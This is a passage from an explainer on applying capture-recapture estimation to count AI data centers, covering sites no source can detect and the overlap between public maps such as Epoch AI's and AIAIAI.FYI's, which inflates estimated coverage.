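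The estimate leaves out sites that no source could detect. Suppose the first example was right about its 100 sites, but the country has another 50 that are too small for satellites to detect and share an electricity meter with a factory. The two lists and the estimate of 100 would stay the same, but real coverage would be 58 out of 150, or 39%. The method could account for some of those 50 only with a new kind of source, such as informants.

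No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI data centers. The public maps are the obvious data to use, but they are not independent. AIAIAI.FYI's map, for example, uses Epoch AI's data. If every site on a second list were copied from Epoch's, the formula would imply that Epoch had found all the data centers in the world. Partial copying also inflates estimated coverage, but by less. Suppose six of the 12 shared sites in the example are on the second list only because its compilers had seen the first. Removing those six entries leaves lists of 40 and 24 with an overlap of six, which raises the estimated total from 100 to 160 and lowers coverage from 58% to 36%. Before applying the formula, analysts would need to know how the compilers first learned of each site.
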